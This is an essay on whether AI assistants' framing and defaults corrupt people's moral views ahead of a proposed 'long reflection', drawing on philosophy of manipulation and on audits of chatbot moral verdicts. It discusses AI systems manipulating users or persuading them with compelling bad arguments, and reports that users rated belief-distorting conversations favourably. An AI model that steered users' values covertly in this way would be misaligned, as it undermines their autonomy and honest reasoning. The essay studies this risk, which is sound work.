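# How AI assistants influence people's moral views now, and whether this damages later moral reflection

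## The plan to leave moral questions to later, and the worry about it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer moral questions, advise people on private dilemmas and help them write about contested issues, and in doing so they may change what users think is right and wrong. This matters for a plan, favoured by some philosophers of the long-term future, to leave the hardest moral questions until people can think them through with the help of better AI. The plan depends on human moral judgment being reasonably sound by then, so waiting is riskier than it looks if assistants are already making that judgment worse.

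### Why some moral questions might wait

Philosophers have long argued about how much animal suffering counts, whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence, and what people owe to minds unlike their own. The argument for postponing much of this work is that a wrong answer matters most when someone acts on it irreversibly and at great scale, such as by settling other star systems under one set of values. Decisions of that size are still some way off. A catastrophe that ends civilisation could come sooner, so the work of preventing it can't be left until later. Moral philosophy may be easier to postpone because AI keeps getting better at intellectual work, and a later system could produce in seconds what takes a person an hour now.

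In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that securing the future takes priority because only the present generation can do it, while the next generation can take up the question of what an optimal world would be. In *How long is the long reflection?*, an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought, Torges (2026) summarizes and then disputes the argument that if AI compresses a century of intellectual progress into a decade, it should compress moral reflection too.

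The argument applies to only some moral questions. Farmers, shoppers and legislators act every day on some view of how animals should be treated, and a better view in thirty years would come too late for animals that die before then.

### The long reflection

The best-known version of the plan is the long reflection, the second of three phases into which Ord divides humanity's future. In the first, humanity reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low. In the second, it works out the best use of its potential, and in the third, it achieves it. Ord compares this to putting out fires, then fitting alarms and sprinklers, and only then deciding what to do with the resources. In a passage from his book *The Precipice* (2020), reproduced in the blog post *For A Deep Reflection*, he imagines people finally having time to consider which of their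 possible futures they truly want.

William MacAskill, the other main advocate, worries about moral error. In the summary of its 2018 interview with him, 80,000 Hours suggests that a species about to spread to the stars might first spend hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection, to avoid spreading its mistakes too.

Nobody has settled how long the reflection would take. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry, collects proposals that run from centuries to millions of years. The shortest, "centuries (or more)", comes from Ord's book, though in his 80,000 Hours interview he said the period could be as long as it needs to be. By 2026 some writers were considering months. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* attributes the difference to whether people defer to AI advisers. It could take thousands of years if people insist on going through the whole process themselves,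 but perhaps months if they are willing to rely on those advisers.

Torges thinks the short estimate fails to distinguish learning facts from changing one's values. People can learn facts about as fast as AI allows, but in his view they cannot change their values that fast, because hearing that a wiser version of oneself would give up revenge does not make one stop wanting it. People could hand the decision to an AI system, but they would still have to choose whether it serves the values they hold now, serves the values they would come to hold, or follows moral facts they may dislike. He allows that learning would be enough if there are moral facts and grasping them is sufficient to move anyone to act on them. Otherwise, the values people start with matter whether reflection takes months or millennia.

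The EA Forum entry also describes an objection to the order of the plan's stages, which it credits to Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. The objection is that getting rid of nearly all existential risk would take large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which the long reflection was supposed to consider first. If the objection is right, people will settle some of the biggest moral questions before the long reflection begins, using whatever views they hold at the time. People's moral judgment over the next few decades would then matter more, because no later review could undo those choices.

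The advocates do not assume that good reflection will happen by itself. Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, asked him whether the long reflection might end up looking more like politics than philosophy. Ord granted that political discourse is now very poor and far below his standard of a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill sets out a more general successor to the idea. The conditions he proposes for a society on course for a very good future include people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. Assistants could plausibly strengthen or weaken either of these.

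### What reflection works with

People often describe careful moral thinking as working toward reflective equilibrium, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. They reach this state by adjusting both their moral principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit.

A cook might believe that pain matters equally whoever feels it, and also see nothing wrong with boiling a lobster alive. If she learns that lobsters probably feel pain, she has to revise one of these beliefs. She may conclude that boiling lobsters alive is wrong. Or she may decide that pain counts for less in simpler minds, and then notice that this principle also discounts a newborn child's pain, which she refuses to accept. So she revises her beliefs again, and she reaches equilibrium when none of them conflict.

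The method draws on little beyond the judgments people already have and what they learn along the way. If a cook got all their recipes, news and advice from a source that never mentioned the lobster's interests, they might not notice any conflict and would be in equilibrium from the start.

### How assistants come to have moral leanings

An assistant is a chatbot or agent, run on a large language model, that the public uses for advice, writing and information. Its developers first train the model to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, which contains nearly every moral outlook people have put into words. They then train it towards the answers they prefer, using examples, scores from human raters or other models, and written statements of how it should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. They usually also add instructions that the model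 receives before each conversation. Each of these steps favours some answers to moral questions over others, whether or not anyone meant to teach ethics.

Two results of this training come up repeatedly in research on moral influence. One is the default, the answer or stance an assistant gives when the user hasn't asked for a particular one. The other is framing, which features of a moral question the assistant puts first and how it words them. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home against his wishes. By default, an assistant might recommend the move, decline to recommend anything, or ask her what she thinks she owes him. It might open with his autonomy, her exhaustion or the cost, all without saying anything false.

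MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that AI companies have a great deal of latitude here. They give the example of someone who asks an AI whom to vote for, who may have only weak initial views on the question and on how to think it through, and would be content with many kinds of response. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill added that even at the leading companies, only a few people decide the assistant's character.

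MacAskill and Davidson also give the main reason to doubt this. Competition may push every company towards the assistant that customers like best, or towards assistants that each customer can adjust, and the developers' own moral choices would then have little effect. They reply that companies with quite different cultures survive side by side, and that few users would switch assistants over a mildly annoying habit of encouraging them to reflect. The dispute matters more for who could fix a harmful influence than for whether there is one, since an assistant shaped by the market would still have moral leanings.

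### How many people use them, and for what

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in early 2026, and ChatGPT is only one of several large assistants. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure as its starting point. It is much less certain how many of those people want moral advice, because the count does not separate the woman with the ailing father from someone who wants a recipe. People can also encounter a moral view without asking for advice, because an assistant that drafts a letter to a landlord or summarises a news story emphasises some points over others.

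Zheng and colleagues studied who most often asks AI chatbots for moral advice. They preregistered two surveys of Americans from the online panel Prolific, with 348 people in March 2025 and 347 that September, and balanced both samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Respondents rated how often they ask, from 1 for never to 7 for once a day or more. The more religious respondents were, the more often they tended to ask, even though religious institutions have warned against relying on AI for such advice. How often people asked correlated with how often they prayed and attended services at 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, and with how religious they considered themselves at 0.21 and 0.27. Both links remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and political orientation. They are moderate, since even a correlation of 0.33 leaves about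 nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

Religious respondents also sought moral advice more often from thirteen sources that were neither religious nor AI. When tested alone, this general habit of consulting others statistically accounted for 81 percent of the association in the first survey and 66 percent in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for roughly a third in each survey when tested alone. Believing that morality is objective accounted for almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that believers consult chatbots in addition to their existing advisers, not in place of them.

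That reading is reasonable, but the data give it only limited support. Each person answered once, so the surveys cannot show causation. They measured both the habit and the outcome on the same seven-point scale, so people who tend to pick high numbers would account for some of the correlation. Religiously active respondents with wider access to other advisers did ask chatbots more often, which fits the conclusion, but the pattern did not hold on the study's other measures of religiosity and interest. The surveys do not estimate the national share of people who seek moral advice from AI, and an online panel would be a poor basis for such an estimate. They also do not show whether anyone follows the advice. They do provide evidence against the guess that people with a strong moral tradition of their own avoid assistants.

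### The worry, in five premises

One of the long reflection's main advocates has helped to state the worry about it. MacAskill and Davidson expect people to form close relationships with AI advisers, therapists and friends, which will shape their ethical views and also their ideas about how to reflect. Some of that influence will arrive second-hand, through other people whose own AIs have shaped them. Whether this threatens the plan to wait depends on an argument with five premises:

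1. Assistants change people's moral views now.
2. Some of that change is corruption, meaning a change in moral views, or in the ability to form them, that makes later reflection worse.
3. The change lasts, and it spreads through the population.
4. Later reflection will draw on the changed views.
5. Later reflection cannot fully repair them.

If all five premises are true, later reflection ends up somewhere worse than it would have without the assistants' influence, and the case for waiting is somewhat weaker. The argument needs every premise, so someone who gave each an 80 percent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give the conclusion about a one in three chance. Without premise 2 there would be no reason to worry, since assistants that improved people's moral thinking could improve later reflection in the same way.

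The premises need very different kinds of evidence. Testing whether assistants change moral views takes experiments, especially ones that randomly assign people to talk or write with an assistant and then compare their judgments with a control group's. Audits of what assistants say show which direction any influence would take. Surveys like Zheng and colleagues' show who is exposed to it.

No experiment can establish by itself that a change in someone's moral views is corruption. Someone who drops an old conviction after an hour with an assistant may have lost something or learned something, and philosophers dispute the criterion for telling these apart. Once there is a criterion, it becomes useful to measure things such as whether the person can give reasons for the new view or whether the assistant misled them.

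To learn how long an influence lasts, researchers follow up with the same people weeks or months later. To measure how widely it spreads, they can look for homogenization, a loss of variety in the views, values or reasons that people hold or encounter. They can compare what many users write with and without an assistant, follow opinion surveys over years, or model how views pass from one person to another.

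Later moral reflection has not happened yet, so the claim that it will draw on views changed by AI assistants rests on argument about how that reflection would work, including whose judgments it would start from and who would choose the AI systems that help. Some current facts are also relevant, such as how much developers train new models on text that people wrote with the help of older ones.

Whether later reflection could repair the damage depends partly on path dependence, which is how much the conclusions people reach depend on where they start and the order in which they encounter considerations. History offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Koehler said that factory farming and climate change keep getting worse even though the arguments are clear and more and more people care. Ord replied that nearly every English-speaking country had an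 environment minister within ten years of the environmental movement's start. He took such cases as a sign that a new concern can become common-sense morality within a generation, but granted that whether it then determines what people do is a further question.

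## When a change of moral view is corruption and when it is learning

*Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a 2018 blog post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, compares human values to a machine-learning system. Such systems tend to work well on inputs like the ones they trained on and badly on others. A classifier trained on daytime photographs may mislabel a street at night. An attacker can also build adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool the system. For instance, changing a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier label it a gibbon. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these weaknesses. In the comments he suggested that people behave sensibly only in a small range of the situations they could face, and that much of their behaviour just outside that range would be bad. If a computer game evolved creatures that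 seemed sentient, a player's upbringing would give little help in deciding whether to switch it off.

Dai's two problems are unintended and deliberate corruption. An AI that sincerely tries to help might cause the unintended kind by giving people new powers faster than they can develop morally. While trying to find out what people most want, it might in effect search for the inputs that their judgment handles worst. If a user asks for a moral argument, it might also produce one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. In deliberate corruption, people use AI to change others' values for their own benefit. Dai thought this would be easier to do than to prevent, because an attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new values, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People could refuse all outside contact, but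 that would stunt their moral development.

One commenter thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and so notice when their quick reactions are wrong. Dai replied that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, namely persuasive bad arguments. He said that intuition and reasoning can check each other but sometimes both go wrong in the same direction, and he suggested Nazism and cults as cases where people had exploited this. His examples make it plausible that human values can fail this way, but they do not show how often ordinary conversations with an assistant cause such failures.

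### Wrong by whose standard?

Another commenter raised a more basic objection, that it is hard to see how a person's values could be wrong unless there is an objective morality. An image classifier makes a mistake when its label differs from the correct one, which people supply. The commenter argued that nobody supplies correct answers for a person's values, so without an objective morality those values are themselves the standard.

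Dai answered that people's reactions far outside familiar situations may be close to random, and that it seems wrong to treat such reactions as their real values. The commenter replied that anything a person values for its own sake has no further justification and is arbitrary in that sense. Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought some values were less arbitrary than others. A value someone learned as a child, about familiar situations, seemed to him less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. He thought random extrapolations to unfamiliar situations were more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

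A person's values can be wrong by their own standards, because most people have convictions that conflict and views about which of their own judgments to trust. A father who punished his son in a rage and regrets it the next day is judging himself by a standard he already held. The objection would be strong against someone with a single consistent set of values. Appealing to a person's own standards also doesn't help us assess an influence that changes those standards along with the judgment.

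Someone may realise ten years later that their values misfired in a situation, or a friend may see it straight away. A third commenter overlooked these possibilities in arguing that either people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and they are immune. Plans to postpone moral questions depend on people recognising such mistakes later.

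### Four tests and one case

Philosophers who write about autonomy, manipulation and the origins of belief have proposed various marks of a bad change of mind. Four of them could serve as tests for corruption:

1. The truth test: the new view is further from the moral truth than the old one.
2. The endorsement test: the person would reject the change on learning how it came about.
3. The reasons test: the change bypassed the person's assessment of reasons.
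4. The reversal test: the same process would have produced the opposite view just as easily.

Suppose Doreen promised her brother, before he died, that she would never sell the boat he had built. She has always assumed that this binds her as firmly as a promise to a living person. Three years later she is struggling with the mooring fees, her niece needs money for a nursing course, and Doreen asks an assistant to help her write to the family about the boat. Every draft opens with how the money would help her niece. The promise comes near the end, described accurately as something that comforted her brother at the time, and nothing else in the drafts is false either. After a few weeks Doreen believes that promises to the dead don't bind anyone, because there is nobody left to disappoint. The company that built the assistant never considered whether such promises are binding. During training,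 its raters happened to prefer answers that began with the practical needs of living people.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the dead can be wronged. If they can, Doreen's change is corruption by the truth test, however well she reasoned. If they can't, she has moved towards the truth, and would have done so even if the assistant had persuaded her with a forged letter from her brother. The truth test captures much of what people want from later reflection, but it is little use in the meantime, because the questions people would postpone are the ones they can't yet answer.

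The endorsement test is easier to apply. Suppose someone explains to Doreen why the drafts began where they did. She shrugs and says that something had to come first, and that there is still nobody left to disappoint. By this test she has learned something. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes a more careful version, which the philosopher John Christman proposed as an account of autonomy. On this account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. If Doreen were too exhausted to think, she would not meet these conditions.

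People can't easily judge whether a change in their moral views was corruption or learning, because the influence has already changed the person judging. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If asked which desire to keep, she would choose the one she was taught. Asking people before the change doesn't solve the problem. A man who grew up despising foreigners might object in advance to anything that would lead him to like them, including working beside them for a year.

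Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) met a version of this difficulty in *Who's in Charge?*, when they used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted a value judgment as distorted if it was not authentic to the user's own values. Transcripts rarely show what those values are, so the researchers looked for signs such as later regret. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 percent, but they detected no distorted value judgments. They point out that distortion may go undetected because people may never return to the chat to express regret. Value judgments pose a further problem, because someone whose values have shifted along with the judgment has nothing to regret.

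Work on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get, has dealt with a similar puzzle since the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). Elster's example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Doreen may be doing something similar. She struggles to pay for the mooring, and she would find it easier to give up the boat if the promise had never bound her.

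*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Donald Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences people adapt to their circumstances are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has no reason to disown her new taste. Colburn draws the line at what he calls covert influence, where a person can keep a preference on its actual basis only if that basis stays hidden from them. The runner can know exactly why she took up swimming and still love it, but the fox in Aesop's fable could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

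This suggests that the endorsement test should require the person to learn what changed their mind, not just some true facts about the conversation. Doreen shrugged when she heard about the order of the drafts, but she might not shrug if she learned that the mooring fees had persuaded her. In practice, perhaps nobody knows what persuaded her.

### Did reasons do the work?

Doreen can give a respectable reason for her new view, and recent AI safety research puts a lot of weight on this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and contrasts it with influence that works without their full awareness or understanding.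 Doreen's case has elements of both. She examined the argument that there is nobody left to disappoint, but she never noticed that every draft left her brother until last.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate, even though the two figures carry the same information. Whether a surgeon who exploits this framing effect is manipulating the patient depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have variously described it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure.

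In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. If Doreen could not easily have noticed the pattern in her drafts, it was hidden in this sense. On Colburn's narrower account, the pattern was not covert, because she kept her view after hearing about it. Robert Noggle's trickery account includes getting someone to pay too much attention to what matters less. Applying this account to Doreen requires knowing whether the niece's needs matter less than the promise, which is part of the moral question she was trying to answer.

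Definitions that focus on argument also exclude some changes that look like learning. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it himself, though he presumably already knew it was very unpleasant. Applying the Golden Rule involves imagining how an action would feel to the person it affects, and few would call that manipulation, even when it works more through feeling than through fact.

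*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support users' agency, makes the opposite mistake. Its scoring guide lists unsolicited counterarguments among the subtle tactics for steering users away from a value they have stated, and deducts three points for them. An assistant could lose those points by telling Doreen, unasked, the best argument against her belief about promises. By the reasons test, that is close to a model of good influence if the argument is honest and she has room to reject it. Penalizing every such challenge would protect people's existing views, including the bad ones, though a penalty makes sense for an assistant that badgers people.

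Many definitions of manipulation also require that someone intend it, and nobody intended to change Doreen's mind. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) leaves open whether an AI system's output can count as manipulation when no user intends it. The answer matters less for corruption, because although intention affects who is to blame, an unplanned influence could damage later reflection just as much as a planned one. Dai treated unintended corruption as a problem in its own right for this reason.

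### Could it as easily have gone the other way?

The reversal test comes from debunking arguments, which challenge a belief by pointing to its cause. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates them with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. Evolutionary debunkers similarly argue that people's values lack justification because natural selection shaped them and does not track moral truth.

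If the raters had preferred answers that began with commitments, Doreen's drafts would have opened with her brother, and she might have ended up surer than ever that the promise bound her. Her change of view is therefore suspect under the reversal test. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots did push people in either direction, towards stricter or more lenient moral judgments, and the shifts lasted two weeks.

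Applied without limits, the test would undermine almost every belief. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) proposes a limit. It starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on the world, while Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova argues that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. Being unable to prove that they are reliable is not enough, because nobody could prove this for all their beliefs at once.

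Cohen had such a reason, if there is a fact of the matter. He thought the two universities equally good, but one of them must have led its students to a false view, and it could have been his. Doreen has a comparable reason, because whether a rater likes practical openings has no obvious connection with whether promises to the dead are still binding. She should therefore be less confident in her new view, but she need not return to her old one, which she may have got from her parents in much the same way.

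Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, argues more narrowly that learning about an arbitrary influence should lower a person's confidence only if the influence put them at risk of breaking their own standards of reasoning. His example is an airline pilot who learns that she is at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs judgment without warning. She should doubt her fuel calculation, even if it is flawless. But if Oxford and Harvard had taught different standards, and students at each had applied them perfectly, discovering this would give no student a special reason for doubt. It would only remind them of the much more general sceptical worry that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can still be unjustified.

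This disagreement matters for assistants. If the drafts made Doreen careless, Vavova and Elga would both tell her to be less confident. But suppose years of conversation had taught her to count only effects on living people as moral reasons, and she applied this standard without error. On Elga's view she would have no special reason to doubt her conclusions, although this change is probably more damaging than carelessness. An onlooker with different standards could still object. However, the people who reflect later may have acquired their standards in the same way as Doreen, and then nobody would have different standards on which to base an objection.

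The result of the reversal test also depends on how one describes the process. What Doreen did can be accurately described as reading whatever the assistant put first, which could easily have produced the opposite view. It can also be accurately described as asking who would suffer from a broken promise, which probably couldn't have.

### Which tests need moral facts

Doreen's change of view is learning by the endorsement test and suspect by the reversal test, and the reasons test can go either way depending on the definition. If the assistant had forged a letter in which her brother released her from the promise, and she would have given up her new view on discovering the forgery, the change would be corruption by both the endorsement and reasons tests, though it might still be progress by the truth test.

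Some of this disagreement depends on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. The truth test, taken at face value, needs such facts. So does the reversal test in its strongest form, because a process can fail to track the moral truth only if there is one. Dale and Saad point out that nobody can debunk the rules of etiquette by showing that different attitudes would have produced different rules, since people's attitudes determine those rules. Some philosophers, including Sharon Street, think that moral facts depend on people's attitudes too. If so, assistants that changed everyone's attitudes might also change the moral facts, and nobody would have moved away from the truth. A defender of this view could still call the change corruption, but would have to explain why the earlier attitudes should count over the later ones.

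The endorsement test relies only on the person's reaction to a true account of what happened, so it doesn't require moral facts. The reasons test requires standards of good reasoning, which can be the person's own. Someone unsure whether moral facts exist can use both tests, and each partly compensates for the other's weaknesses. Evidence that Doreen never had a chance to weigh a reason would be grounds to distrust her endorsement, and her reaction to learning about the framing helps show whether the framing mattered.

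All four tests judge a change in a particular view, but people can also lose some of their ability to form views. *The Ethics of Generative AI* warns that routine reliance on persuasive systems could erode users' capacity for independent judgment. Sharma and colleagues consider the loss of a skill harmful only when the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what one values or acting on those values. By that standard, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. Moral judgment, however, is integral in this way. Doreen would be easier to correct if she were wrong about promises but could still follow an argument against her view than if she held the right view but could no longer follow arguments about it.

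### The objection that influence is nothing new

Parents, churches, schools and newspapers shaped people's moral views long before AI assistants existed. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that the same causes that made someone a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. If no one's views were ever free of influence, there are no untouched views for assistants to corrupt, and singling out assistants may seem unfair.

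The objection shows that a change is not corruption merely because an assistant caused it. But none of the four tests requires a baseline of views that nobody has influenced. Colburn, following Gerald Dworkin, says that independence means freedom from a certain sort of influence, not from all influence. For the worry about later reflection, the relevant comparison is with what the same people would have come to think through the families, schools and media they would have had anyway. Some of those older influences were corrupting too, as Dai's example of Nazism shows, so their long history does not justify assistants' influence.

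The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse deliberate influence, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a subway train so crowded that he cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an assistant has to present something first, but that does not excuse a company for choosing the order to win people over. The analogy is weaker when nobody chose the order, as in Doreen's case, but becomes somewhat stronger once a company learns of the effect and decides to keep it.

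A more ambitious reply is that assistants are more dangerous than older influences for four reasons: their scale, their shared source, their interactivity, and how few people set their dispositions. Scale is the weakest of these reasons because older influences also had it. The Catholic Church has more than a billion members, and television reached huge audiences. An influence that is harmless to each person does not become corrupting by reaching a billion people, although a corrupting influence does more total harm when it reaches more people.

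A shared source matters more because it can remove the signs that something has gone wrong. Cohen became suspicious of his belief because Harvard students disagreed with him, and he might never have questioned it if every philosopher had gone to Oxford. Vavova notes that a lack of dissent doesn't show that a belief is reliable, but it removes one of the most common ways of finding out that it isn't. State churches and national broadcasters also had some of this effect. Today's users can choose among several companies' assistants, so the strength of this concern depends on how similar those assistants are.

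An assistant can answer a person's particular doubts, as a good teacher or parent does, which makes it better than a sermon at both explaining and persuading. Unlike any teacher, it can also have its manner adjusted through training on the reactions of a vast number of people. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Developers who train on such ratings could move an assistant towards whatever people find agreeable without anyone deciding to, which is close to the unintended search for weak points that Dai described.

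A small number of people set an assistant's dispositions, but this also has precedents in popes, press owners and ministers of education. Readers usually knew a newspaper's politics, however, and parents could look at a school's textbooks. A user like Doreen sees only her own conversation, so she has little chance of noticing a tendency that shows up across thousands of conversations. The four differences bear more on how far a bad influence could spread and how long it could go unnoticed than on whether a given change is corruption. A further difference favours assistants, because researchers can examine them in ways they could never examine a parent or a priest. They can ask an assistant Doreen's question a thousand times, vary the details, and count how often her brother comes last.

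## What assistants say on moral questions: framing, defaults, narrow values and agreement

Researchers have run tests much like this on questions from real people. Many use posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were part of and ask strangers who was in the wrong. A post might ask whether the writer was wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Commenters reply with one of a few standard verdicts, such as that the writer, the other person or nobody is at fault. The forum gives researchers thousands of everyday dilemmas with human verdicts, though its users aren't representative of the public.

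### The wording of the question

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how much presentation affects the verdicts that GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B give on 2,939 of these posts. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to leave the conflict unchanged. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail such as the weather, while others added a sentence hinting at who was to blame or retold the story from another point of view.

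The researchers also varied how they asked for the verdict. In one variation, they asked for the explanation first. In another, they moved their instructions into the system prompt, the text a developer gives the model before a conversation starts. In a third, they gave no instructions and inferred the verdict from the model's advice.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Trivial details | 7.5% |
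| An added hint about blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, free-form advice | 55.0% |

When the models were given the same unaltered post several times, they contradicted themselves in about 4 to 13 percent of cases, so the trivial edits made little or no difference. Changing the point of view clearly did make a difference, mainly by moving the models from blaming one person towards blaming both or neither. People who tell their own story may leave out what they did wrong, so a careful judge might trust a third-person account more. That could justify some of the changes in verdict, but it would not explain the main pattern.

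A hint about blame can be real evidence, as when the writer adds that the other person has done this before, but other hints change only the tone. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him, and Claude 3.7 called him paternalistic. This was typical, as sentences in which writers justified themselves slightly raised the share of verdicts against them.

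Most of the instability was in close cases. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0 percent of the time across the rewrites, compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts that the other person was at fault. People would probably waver over many of the same posts. But people have the most reason to ask for advice in close cases, and a user who gets one confident answer can't tell that another phrasing would have produced a different one.

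The free-form result matters most, because few people ask an assistant to choose a verdict from a fixed list. The models blamed the writer in 38.2 percent of cases when asked to choose one, but in 9.2 percent when responding freely to the story. They gave no verdict in another 21.0 percent of the free-form responses, and many of the remaining responses offered sympathy and practical suggestions. Across all the changes of format, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the writer to clearing them, and 395 changed from clearing to blaming.

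Two limitations weaken these figures somewhat. The sample for the format tests contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so it had more close cases than the forum does. A model also sorted the free-form answers into categories, and two people who sorted 100 of them agreed on the exact category only 66.1 percent of the time. But they agreed 88.7 percent of the time on whether the answer implicated the writer, so their disagreement probably can't account for a fourfold fall in blame. Audits that force a verdict therefore measure behavior that most users never see.

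### What assistants favour by default

Chatbots asked about policies endorsed existing plans 70 percent of the time and new ones 34 percent, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (October 2026). The figures come from "Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice", a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*.

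ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how the researchers tested six chatbots on 24 policy scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would give up 1 percent of the emissions they save. The chatbot says no. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it. The researchers ran each scenario both as a new plan and as an existing one, with the size of the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and collected 28,800 answers in all.

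To match the averages, a chatbot that accepted every plan below some cost limit would need a limit of 34 percent for new plans and 70 percent for existing ones. Real chatbots were less consistent than this, as the turbine example shows.

Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own and its existence suggests that somebody once thought it through. These reasons could decide a close case, but they seem too weak to justify doubling the approval rate across the whole range of trade-offs. The researchers also found no strong sign of the preference in advice on recipes or home heating, and they describe their result on cars as tentative.

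On moral questions, a default of this kind has no fixed direction. Suppose one country has banned cages for laying hens and its neighbour has not. The same assistant might advise the first country's officials to keep the ban and the second's not to introduce one, although the hens and the costs are alike. Under the reversal test, this kind of result is suspect because the advice follows whichever law is in force. The default would also work against moral reform generally, including reforms that later reflection might endorse.

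Models' moral advice also seems to favour inaction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study by Maximilian Maier and colleagues on omission bias, the tendency to prefer inaction to action in hard moral choices. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Unlike people's answers, the models' answers also changed depending on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given choice, with a lean towards "no". In the turbine example, a chatbot could have given both of its answers by saying "no", first to introducing the pause and then to repealing it. When an answer leaves things as they are, it can therefore be hard to tell whether it reflects a bias towards existing policy, towards inaction or towards the word "no".

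### Which values come up

Doreen's assistant opened each draft with her niece's needs. This kind of framing, in the answer rather than the question, is harder to measure than a verdict, but researchers can count the values that appear in a model's stated reasons.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this for the Moral Dilemma Dataset, their set of 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They collected 51,776 human judgments of whether the behaviour was acceptable and why, about 32 per dilemma. Because the forum may have been in the models' training data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it could no longer identify as coming from there. They then asked ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen, for as many judgments on each dilemma as people had given.

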